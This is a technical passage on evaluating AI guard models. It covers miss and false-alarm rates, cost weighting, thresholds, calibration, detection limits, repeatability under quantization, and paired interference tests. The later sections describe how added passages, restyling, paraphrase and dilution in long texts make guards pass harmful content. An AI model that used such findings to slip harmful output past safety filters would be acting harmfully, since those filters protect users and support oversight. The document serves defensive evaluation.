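Safety-Flag is one of the few comparisons that test general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items and report both error rates. Hu took 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven public test sets and converted the labels to "flag" or "do not flag". The sets include BeaverTails, ToxiGen (statements about social groups) and XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming. Hu published every decision and confidence score, so an adopter can recalculate the results for the sets closest to its own use.

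Two AI judges relabelled 150 items to check the converted labels. Their agreement with Hu's labels was high overall (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87) but lower on the 25 items from the Aegis set (0.68 and 0.61).

The general-purpose models erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Removing any one test set did not change the models' ranking, but the rates are sensitive to prompt wording, so Hu kept the wording fixed.

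For the four dedicated guards, Hu averaged the results over six test sets and left out the seventh, on everyday moral judgements, which such models don't cover.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

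All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm, while ShieldGemma's policy covers only four. Its 50.2% miss rate is a fair reason for caution about using it as a general filter, but an adopter who needs only those four types would need results for them alone. The figures for WildGuard and Aegis may overstate their accuracy, because each model's training data overlaps with the test set of the same name.

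A guard model can also miss too much on one test set and flag too much on another. Liu, Huang and colleagues found in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) that Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and flagged 5% of the non-toxic ones. On chatbot replies from HarmBench, it missed 3.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones. An adopter shouldn't assume that a model known for being cautious or permissive will behave that way on the adopter's own material.

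### Putting a cost on each error

To compare models with different balances of error, Hu uses the formula

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm. R is the average cost per item, counted in false alarms.

Hu applied the formula to the six general-purpose models at five levels of prevalence, from 1% to 50%, weighting a miss 1, 5 or 10 times as heavily as a false alarm (λ). With equal weights, OLMo had the lowest weighted error at a prevalence of up to 10%. With λ at 5 or 10, OLMo ranked first only at 1%. Qwen2.5-32B ranked first from 5% upwards, except at 50% with λ at 10, the only case in which Gemma ranked first.

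This comparison leaves out using no filter, which has a cost of π × λ per item. With Hu's error rates, no filter has a lower cost than OLMo in all five cases where the comparison favors OLMo. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, the cost per item is 0.102 with OLMo and 0.010 with no filter. In the case where the comparison favors Gemma, flagging everything would have a slightly lower cost (0.500 against 0.511). An adopter who uses the formula should therefore include both no filter and flagging everything as options.

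The next table gives the cost per 1,000 messages for the four dedicated guards, again using Hu's error rates and assuming 1% of messages are harmful.

| Option | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flag everything | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 43 | 88 | 540 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51 | 82 | 393 |
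| WildGuard 7B | 131 | 141 | 239 |
| Aegis 7B | 187 | 202 | 352 |

No filter is the best option in the first column, Llama Guard 3 in the second, and WildGuard in the third. A filter is worth having only if a miss does more harm than the false alarms that come with each correct flag. At this prevalence, Llama Guard 3 raises about seven false alarms for every correct flag.

λ is hard to choose. It depends on what happens after a flag and on the harm, since missing a request for nerve-agent instructions is much worse than missing an insult. An adopter should set a separate λ for each harm category and check whether the preferred model changes as λ varies over a plausible range.

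### Choosing a threshold

When a guard model has a visible score, its error rates depend on the threshold, and the default of 0.5 can be a bad choice. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested ShieldGemma 2B on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with chatbot replies. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 90.9 out of 100, so the model generally gave harmful replies higher scores than harmless ones. But at a threshold of 0.5 its F1 was only 26.2, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the harmful replies.

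To choose a threshold, the developer needs labelled data that is not used in the final test. If the aim is a 1% false-alarm rate, the developer can score 1,000 harmless items from this data and find the value that only ten of them exceed. The developer then fixes that threshold and measures sensitivity and specificity on the test set. Even 1,000 items set the threshold only roughly, because ten false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 1.8%.

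A developer who tunes the threshold on the test set will report inflated results. The headline averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* have this problem because they use the better result for each test set from either strict mode or loose mode, which counts "controversial" as safe. *Exstill* does the same. For the largest model on ToxicChat and Aegis, picking the better mode each time gives an average F1 of 87, whereas using strict mode throughout gives 80 and loose mode 79. An adopter has to choose one mode without knowing the right answers, so the lower figures are more realistic.

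Some guard models output a score but have almost no usable range of thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before it answers were at zero or one. When the false-alarm rate was held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A threshold is also specific to one version of a model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals and keep their old threshold after the language model changes. It counts a classifier as damaged if the update at least doubles the false-alarm rate or cuts it by at least half. Adopters could use the same limits to decide when to reset a threshold.

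### Should recall decide the ranking?

Harsh and colleagues rank guard models by recall and consider a model that catches only 25% of unsafe content inadequate, however precise it is. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers finance, health care and law, also calls the miss rate the most critical measure for safety-critical uses. The case for recall is strong when a miss could lead to a death and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, as with the homework chatbot's self-harm flag.

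Chu and colleagues give more weight to false alarms, which in their experience of running guard models can badly damage the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Qwen3Guard's strict mode had a better F1 than its loose mode on their Taiwanese test set but tripled the false-alarm rate, and they consider it less practical where false alarms matter most. False alarms can also undermine safety. Hu points out that they overwhelm human reviewers, and a harmful message that no reviewer reaches does as much damage as one the model missed.

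Label errors are another reason for caution about recall. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its developers rechecked 1,420 apparent failures of their model and attributed 77% of the misses, but only 3% of the false alarms, to labelling mistakes. They were judging their own model and rechecked only its failures, so the 77% may be too high. If most labelling mistakes do run in that direction, though, ranking models by recall rewards those that flag harmless content wrongly labelled as harmful.

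Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends prioritising recall for clinical tools and child safety, and specificity for social platforms and creative tools. The company ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which releases its own guard models, but the advice doesn't favour any particular model.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if evaluators compare recall at the same false-alarm rate. *ExpGuard* reports recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. A model that flags items at random catches only 1% of the harm at a 1% false-alarm rate, so over-flagging no longer improves a model's ranking. For models that give only verdicts, an adopter can set a maximum false-alarm rate, drop the models that exceed it, and rank the rest by recall. Recall without such a limit is a poor basis for choosing. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues,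 Qwen3Guard has the highest recall, but NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety scores higher on both accuracy and F1.

### When a score can be read as a probability

An adopter may want to block messages that are almost certainly harmful and send doubtful ones to a reviewer. This works best if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of the items with a score of 0.9 really are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the model's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

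ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 95% confident about 800 items and gets 85% of them right, and is 65% confident about another 200 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 9%.

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard models' calibration, covering nine models and 12 test sets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and they regard anything over 10% as poor. Several models were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts. Calibration was worse on prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, where WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 of 92.8%. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the replies. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen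 and 37.3% on replies from Koala.

More recent figures are mostly lower, but they come from different test sets, so they don't prove that calibration has improved.

| Model | Liu and colleagues, prompts | Liu and colleagues, responses | Hu | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16.1% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 14.4% | 18.8% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | – | – | 17.8% | 11.9% |
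| Llama Guard 4 12B | – | – | – | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | – | – | 13.8% |

Lek and colleagues rate Llama Guard 3 above WildGuard, contrary to the other two studies. One of their seven test sets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and WildGuard is often confidently wrong about them. Without PHTest, WildGuard's average would be 8.8% and Llama Guard 3's 9.8%.

A bad filter can also have a low ECE. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking but the highest miss rate. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 37% overall, but 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, so developers should report ECE separately for the two groups.

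The standard repair is temperature scaling. If z is the model's raw value for "unsafe" minus its raw value for "safe", the adjusted score is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

The developer chooses the temperature T that best fits a separate labelled set. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 50%. With T = 6, a score of 99.8% becomes 74%. In Hu's experiments the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six general-purpose models were overconfident. Scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

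Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves one across 0.5, so every verdict at the default threshold stays the same. At any other threshold, changing the temperature has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold. Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as the more flexible method, also adds a constant to z, so it can change verdicts at 0.5 but can't improve the ranking.

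A temperature fitted on one dataset may not work as well on another. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs only on XSTest and applied them to all their test sets, with much smaller gains. Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Adopters should therefore fit the temperature on their own data.

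If the adopter only wants to send doubtful cases to reviewers, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their exact values. Hu measured the errors that would remain if people reviewed the least confident half of each model's verdicts. Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the other half. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because many of its mistakes were confident ones that no reviewer would have seen, a problem temperature scaling can't fix.

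The meaning of a well-calibrated score depends on how common harmful items are. Lek and colleagues convert their model's raw score into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless items are equally common. Under that assumption, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. In traffic where 1% of items are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. An adopter who blocks everything above 0.9 could therefore block more harmless items than harmful ones.

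## Finding the detection limit and testing repeatability

A sensitivity figure averages over blatant and subtle violations, so it doesn't show how subtle a violation can be before a guard model starts to miss it. Laboratories answer the same question about a yes-or-no test by finding its detection limit.

### The S-shaped curve

If a laboratory tests a very weak sample many times, almost every result is negative. A strong sample gives almost all positives. Near the cutoff, random error makes the same sample positive on some runs and negative on others, so the share of positive results traces an S-shaped curve as the concentration x rises. When the random error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the curve is

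share positive = Φ((x − C50) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C50 is the concentration that gives 50% positives. C5 and C95, which give 5% and 95%, lie 1.645σ below and above C50. A steep curve means a narrow interval, and few samples whose result depends on luck.

Westgard and Westgard describe how to check a test's cutoff under EP12. The laboratory prepares one sample at C50, one 20% weaker and one 20% stronger, and runs each 20 to 40 times over five days. The C50 sample should test positive about half the time, and the concentrations that test positive 5% and 95% of the time (C5 and C95) should fall between the other two samples. A laboratory that has developed its own test should document the whole curve of positive rate against concentration. Because counts this small vary by chance, Westgard and Westgard give the range to expect at each point.

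| Concentration | Positives in 20 runs | Positives in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | 0–3 | 0–5 |
| C25 | 1–9 | 5–15 |
| C50 | 6–14 | 14–26 |
| C75 | 11–19 | 25–35 |
| C95 | 17–20 | 35–40 |

With 20 runs, a count of 18 fits both C75 and C95. With 40, the two ranges meet only at 35.

C95 can serve as the detection limit, the weakest concentration that the test reliably finds. If the test reports a numeric signal, the laboratory can calculate the limit from signal values instead. It runs a blank sample 20 times and adds 1.65 standard deviations to the mean signal, which gives a level that about 95% of blanks stay below. It then adds 1.65 standard deviations of the signal from a weak positive sample. For a guard model that reports a score, harmless texts can serve as blanks. But guard scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so a tester should use the 95th percentile of the harmless texts' scores instead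 of their mean and standard deviation.

### Building a graded series

To find a guard model's detection limit, the tester needs texts that go from harmless to clearly harmful in steps. The steps can vary how severe the harm is, how explicit it is, or how much of a long text is harmful. Each of these needs its own series of texts because they can vary independently. For example, a veiled death threat is severe but not explicit.

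Replicates also have to be different texts at the same level, because evaluators usually run guard models deterministically, and 20 runs on the same text give the same verdict 20 times. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, used this design with general-purpose language models, drawing a new random mix of harmful and harmless sentences 128 times for each setting. The spread in results then comes from differences between texts, whereas in a laboratory it comes mostly from the test itself.

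Another way to get more texts is to reword existing ones. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) generates paraphrases with a language model and uses a second model to remove any that change the meaning. But 20 paraphrases of one threat only show how the guard treats that threat, so most replicates should describe separate situations. Twenty is also a low number when texts are easy to produce, because if a guard flags 19 of 20, its true rate at that level could be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

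### Can anyone justify the levels?

Harm has no unit, so the tester has to defend the order of the levels, and a written rubric helps. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) gives a rubric for chatbot replies on each of 11 topics, with four levels of harm above "safe". For invasion of privacy, a reply that only discusses the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions ready to act on are level 4.

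Comparing independent annotators' ratings can then show whether people apply the rubric in the same way. On 200 of these replies, Fleiss's kappa was 0.53 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. This version of alpha penalises small disagreements less than large ones, so its higher value probably means that many of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose one of five tiers for each text and then had people correct it. The model and the people agreed on 70% of prompts and 63% of chatbot replies.

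Agreement on a rubric doesn't make it objective, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of harm are normative and that their tiers are not universal standards. Levels based on such judgments only rank the texts, so a tester shouldn't calculate a C95 of "level 4.6" or compare detection limits from two different scales. A ranking is still enough to compare two guards on the same texts, or to report that a guard reliably flags texts that fit the description of level 5. The tester should fix the levels before running any guard, because sorting texts by a guard's own results would give a smooth curve on any scale. The tester should also keep texts whose level is disputed and report results both with and without them.

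### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The school with the homework chatbot wants to know how overt bullying must be before its guard model flags it, so it writes 40 messages at each of six levels of overtness.

| Level | Message about a named classmate | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complains about something the classmate did | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| 2 | Jokes about a mistake the classmate made | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
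| 3 | Hints that nobody likes the classmate | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
| 4 | Insults the classmate's looks | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| 5 | Insults the classmate and asks others to join in | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| 6 | Plans to humiliate the classmate in front of the school | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |

C5 falls between levels 1 and 2, C50 between levels 3 and 4, and C95 between levels 5 and 6. Because fractions of a level mean nothing, the school reports the interval as levels 1 to 6 and the detection limit as level 6. This limit is provisional, since catching 39 of 40 messages at level 6 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 87%. Testing about 60 messages at that level with no misses would rule out a miss rate above 5%.

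If the school's policy counts level 3 and above as bullying, the guard catches 108 of 160 such messages, or 68%. A developer who tested only level 6 messages would report 98%. Westgard and Westgard describe a similar problem in laboratories, where the positive samples manufacturers supply are sometimes much too strong to test the cutoff. The curve is so gradual that no threshold would cleanly separate levels 3 and 4 from the complaints and jokes at levels 1 and 2.

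### Detection by severity

The closest published equivalent is a test by Yin and colleagues on 988 chatbot replies with human-checked severity levels.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
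| BingoGuard 8B | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Only BingoGuard, which Yin and colleagues built themselves, reaches 95% at any level, so the other four have no detection limit on this scale. The low figures for level 1 are hard to interpret because other policies may treat those replies as safe. Yin and colleagues left level 1 replies out of BingoGuard's safe-or-unsafe training after finding that they hurt performance on other test sets.

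A higher threshold doesn't reliably pick out the more severe content either. The test set has several replies of different severity for 279 questions. Llama Guard 3's probability of "unsafe" ranked the replies in the wrong order of severity for 56 of those questions, and BingoGuard's did for 80.

Ding and colleagues tested guards at three levels of strictness. The strict setting counts every tier above "benign" as harmful, and the loose setting counts only the top two. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 in the strict setting to 67.1 in the loose one, which they present as evidence that the model adapts poorly to a change of policy. Most of the fall could be due to prevalence. Half of the test items are benign and the other four tiers are equal in size, so the share of harmful items drops from 50% to 25%. If a guard had a sensitivity and specificity of 83% in both settings, its F1 would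 still fall from 83 to 71. On replies in the strict setting, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both scored 66.67, the same as a program that flags everything. Reporting the share of items flagged in each tier would have avoided both problems.

### Detection by toxicity and explicitness

Harsh and colleagues varied the toxicity score above which a RealToxicityPrompts item counts as unsafe. As this cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen3Guard's recall rises from 71% to 92% and Llama Guard 4's from 25% to 50%. Each recall covers every item above the cutoff, along with 11,810 harmful items from other datasets, so these values aren't points on an S-shaped curve. Subtracting the group above each cutoff from the group above the next lower one gives roughly the share of items flagged in the band between them.

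| Toxicity score | Below 0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 24% | 40% | 57% | 76% | 82% | 89% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7% | 9% | 13% | 19% | 23% | 29% |

Qwen3Guard's results look like the middle of an S-shaped curve, with C50 between 0.3 and 0.5, and never fall to 5% or reach 95%. Llama Guard 4's results rise much more slowly, probably because Perspective API's toxicity scores have little to do with that model's hazard categories. Each score also averages the toxicity of a text's opening and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts. If the guards received only the opening, part of the score describes text they did not receive, which would flatten both curves.

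Harsh and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 4 misses 19% of harmful items in explicit categories and 83% in implicit ones, and suggest that it relies on keywords. The first figure closely matches its average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second its average for harassment, profanity and threats. Profanity is hardly implicit, so the gap is weak evidence that the model misses harm because it is implicit. A better test would express the same threat openly, then as a hint, then in words that are threatening only in context. Ghorbanpour and Fraser compared explicit and implicit examples within the same type of harm, such as hate speech, and found that general-purpose models recognised the explicit ones more consistently.

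### Detection in long texts

The harmful share of a text can be measured in a real unit, so a series that varies this share comes closest to a laboratory dilution. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short labelled texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and measured how many of the harmful texts each guard still flagged. They tested 15 guards, counting Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes separately.

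| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Average recall fell by 50 points between the shortest and longest texts. WildGuard's sharp drop was partly due to formatting failures. On the longest texts, 40% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors.

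To find out whether length or dilution lowered recall, they also filled texts of each length with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell from 85% to 68% with this filler and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, so dilution caused most of the decline. For prompts, the guards detected 74% of harmful items when the harmful part made up at least half of the text and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. Recall also declined when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text.

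None of the 15 reached 95% even at 256 words, so the results don't give a C95. A tester who wants one should start with harmful passages that the guard flags when they appear alone, so that the curve measures only the effect of dilution.

Chen and colleagues also tried splitting long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. With the piece size adjusted to the length of the text, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 65 to 82 on their main test set. Splitting also creates more chances for a false alarm. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of 512-word pieces would flag 47% of harmless 32,768-word documents if its errors were independent. An adopter who splits texts should therefore measure specificity on whole documents.

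Some developers already run their own tests on long text. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports precision, recall and false-alarm rate on long conversations, incident summaries and operational reports. An adopter whose chatbot reads uploaded documents would also need those figures broken down by document length and by how much of the document is harmful.

### Does the same text always get the same verdict?

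Language models can choose their words partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. Evaluators usually turn off the randomness by making the model pick the most likely word every time. Hu did this for 25 combinations of model and test set, running each with three seeds, and the standard deviation of the error rates was never above 1.2 percentage points. Ding and colleagues left the randomness on and averaged three runs. An average is fine for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many texts received different verdicts across runs.

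The wording of the instructions matters far more. Hu reworded the moderation policy for four models on three test sets. The model kept its tendency to flag too much or too little in 11 of the 12 cases, but the error rates changed substantially. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%. Hu's prompt offered two lettered options, "flag" and "do not flag", and swapping the letters reversed the tendency in four cases. On a set of everyday moral judgements, the swap raised OLMo-2-7B's false alarm rate from 3% to 73% and lowered its miss rate from 80% to 2%.

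All of these were general-purpose models. Dedicated guards come with a fixed template and may be more consistent, but Hu didn't test this. An adopter should use the developer's template exactly and treat any change in the wording or order of the categories as a change to the test.

### Compression and serving software

Many adopters quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how many of 2,400 decisions quantization changed in two of Cloudflare's decision models. These models may not behave like guard models.

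| Format | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 5.79% | 5.67% |

Other changes had smaller effects. Switching the serving software, changing how many requests the model handles at once, or using a different low-level routine changed at most 0.92% of decisions. Restarting llama.cpp, a popular program, changed no decisions.

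These changes may not show up in overall accuracy. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. In the most extreme case, 4-bit storage reversed 3.99% of one model's decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.03 points, because new errors and corrections almost cancelled out. For a guard model, the new errors could all be in one harm category and the corrections in another.

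There is little evidence on how quantization affects guard models. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 8B detected 33% of attacks at full precision and 28% in an 8-bit version. The test had only about 100 prompts, so this is a difference of about five detections. Even if only five verdicts changed, all in the same direction, five random changes would all go the same way one time in 16. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), Meta's 4-bit guard had a higher F1 and a lower false-alarm rate in English than the uncompressed version, but a lower F1 in three of eight other languages. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that the size and direction of the effect vary among chat models, so an adopter can't assume that one guard's result applies to another.

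Compression can also make a model more sensitive to other conditions, such as the order of prompts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) gave chat models the same 520 harmful prompts in two orders. For one model, the label for whether it had refused changed between the two orders on seven responses at 16 bits and on 50 at 8 bits. A guard that outputs one word has fewer chances to vary than a chatbot that writes a paragraph, but guards that reason before answering may have the same problem.

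To measure repeatability, a tester can run the same items twice under identical conditions and count the verdicts that change, then alter one condition at a time and count again. The tester should report changes from "safe" to "unsafe" and from "unsafe" to "safe" separately for each harm category. Many of the items should be near C50, where a small shift in the score is enough to reverse a verdict, because almost any guard would look stable on a set of blatant violations and obviously harmless messages.

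## Testing interference, harmless lookalikes and deliberate evasion

A guard model that always gives the same verdict on the same text can still change its verdict when someone corrects the spelling. Laboratories call this kind of error interference. CLSI's *Clinical Laboratory Testing Interference* defines it as a medically significant difference in a result caused by something else in the sample, such as a drug the patient has taken or hand cream on the specimen. Laboratories can't easily spot these errors in routine work, so developers have to test for them deliberately.

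### The laboratory interference study

To test whether a substance interferes with a measurement, a laboratory divides a specimen in two, adds the substance to one half and measures both. Everything else stays the same, so any difference comes from the substance. *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (McEnroe, Dimeski and colleagues, 2018), the guideline known as EP07, calls for choosing acceptance criteria before testing.

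The limit varies by test. *Application of the latest CLSI EP guidelines in light-initiated chemiluminescent assay* allowed a 15% difference for a testosterone test, while *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers* allowed 30% for three proteins in the blood. The second study dissolved each drug in a solvent, so it added plain solvent to the control half in case the solvent changed the result.

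Laboratories test a yes-or-no test for interference by counting the results that change. Dekarz, Gawrońska and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Analytical Evaluation of Urine-Based Test for Detection of Pancreatic Cancer*, added large amounts of bacteria or yeast to urine samples. About half the results changed for each microorganism, mostly from negative to positive. Between 75% and 100% of the healthy samples turned positive, while at most 40% of the cancer samples turned negative. These rates exclude samples that the test had initially got wrong, leaving only nine before-and-after pairs per microorganism.

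According to CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry*, no practical testing strategy can find every interferent. A developer can only list the likely ones and report which it tested.

### Paired tests for guard models

To test a guard model, an evaluator takes a labelled text and changes its formatting, spelling, style, dialect or surrounding text while keeping its meaning the same. The guard then judges both versions.

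Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, did this with 600 chatbot replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. They added a short fixed passage before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. Eight automated judges, including two guard models, assessed both versions. The table shows how one passage affected Llama Guard 4's verdicts on the 300 harmful replies.

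| | Flagged with the added passage | Passed with the added passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in original form | 243 | 34 |
| Passed in original form | 1 | 22 |

Sensitivity fell from 92.3% (277 of 300) to 81.3% (244 of 300). McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 265 verdicts that stayed the same and looks only at the 35 that changed. If the passage had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

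p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

For 34 and 1, this is 2 × (1 + 35) / 2^35, or about two in a billion.

Other passages gave different results for the same guard and the same 300 replies.

| Added passage | "Unsafe" to "safe" | "Safe" to "unsafe" | Share of correct flags lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a new claim (first version) | 34 | 1 | 12.3% | below 0.0001 |
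| Makes a new claim (second version) | 23 | 0 | 8.3% | below 0.0001 |
| Changes only the tone, before the reply | 10 | 1 | 3.6% | 0.012 |
| Changes only the tone, after the reply | 0 | 16 | 0% | below 0.0001 |

Testing many passages makes a chance finding more likely, so Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of passages. After the correction, the third result was no longer significant (p = 0.07). The passage in the last row made the guard stricter and raised its sensitivity to 97.7%. This is still interference, because the reply had not changed. The same passage might also cause false alarms on harmless replies, which the study did not test.

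A p-value doesn't show whether an effect is small enough to accept. If an adopter decides beforehand to tolerate losing up to 5% of correct flags, the first passage fails, since the 95% interval for its loss is 8.9% to 16.7%. The interval for the third passage, 2.0% to 6.5%, spans that limit, so the adopter would need to test more replies before deciding.

Inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs can look like interference. DeepSeek-Chat, a general-purpose model in the study, gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of replies when it judged each one three times, a larger share than any passage changed. Llama Guard 4 was much more consistent. Adding the first passage removed 11.9% of its correct flags in all three repeats, so running the guard again would not have caught those replies.

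Zhou and colleagues report the tone-only passages separately because a passage that adds a new claim could be said to change the message's meaning. The tone-only passages overturned an average of only 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts. They argue that messages with the other passages still contain all the harmful material. Human reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 changed verdicts as errors by the judge and attributed the other ten to wrong labels in the original dataset. The reviewer who labelled all the items was one of the researchers.

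Not all guards have this weakness. No passage changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's correct verdicts, less than the 1.5% of replies on which its verdicts were inconsistent anyway. The effect also depends on the grading instructions. With one passage, GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, lost 19.9% of its correct flags under one set of instructions and 1.7% under a shorter set that told it to ignore tone and framing. Adopters who write their own policy for a guard should therefore run paired tests with that exact policy.

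### Style, paraphrase and dialect

Rewriting the whole reply is a more natural test than adding a passage to it, but it can accidentally change the meaning. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies in three styles. A narrative style raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. It raised Llama Guard's false-alarm rate by six points instead. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, so a developer who tests only on neatly formatted replies may overestimate the guard's accuracy on other text.

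Judge models that compare two replies have a similar problem. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), apologetic wording alone shifted judges' preferences about which reply was safer by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and combining several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it. This matters for guard models because developers often use such judges to label test data.

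*Guarding the Meaning* tested six guards on paraphrased replies. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for under 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard. Because a reply is counted if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, these rates rise with the number of paraphrases and aren't comparable with those from Zhou and colleagues.

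A low flip rate can also be a bad sign, because a guard that passes everything has a flip rate of zero. When the researchers trained guards to give every paraphrase the average score of its group, flip rates fell sharply, partly because scores drifted towards "safe", and accuracy dropped. A more cautious training target cut Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%. Developers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside flip rates.

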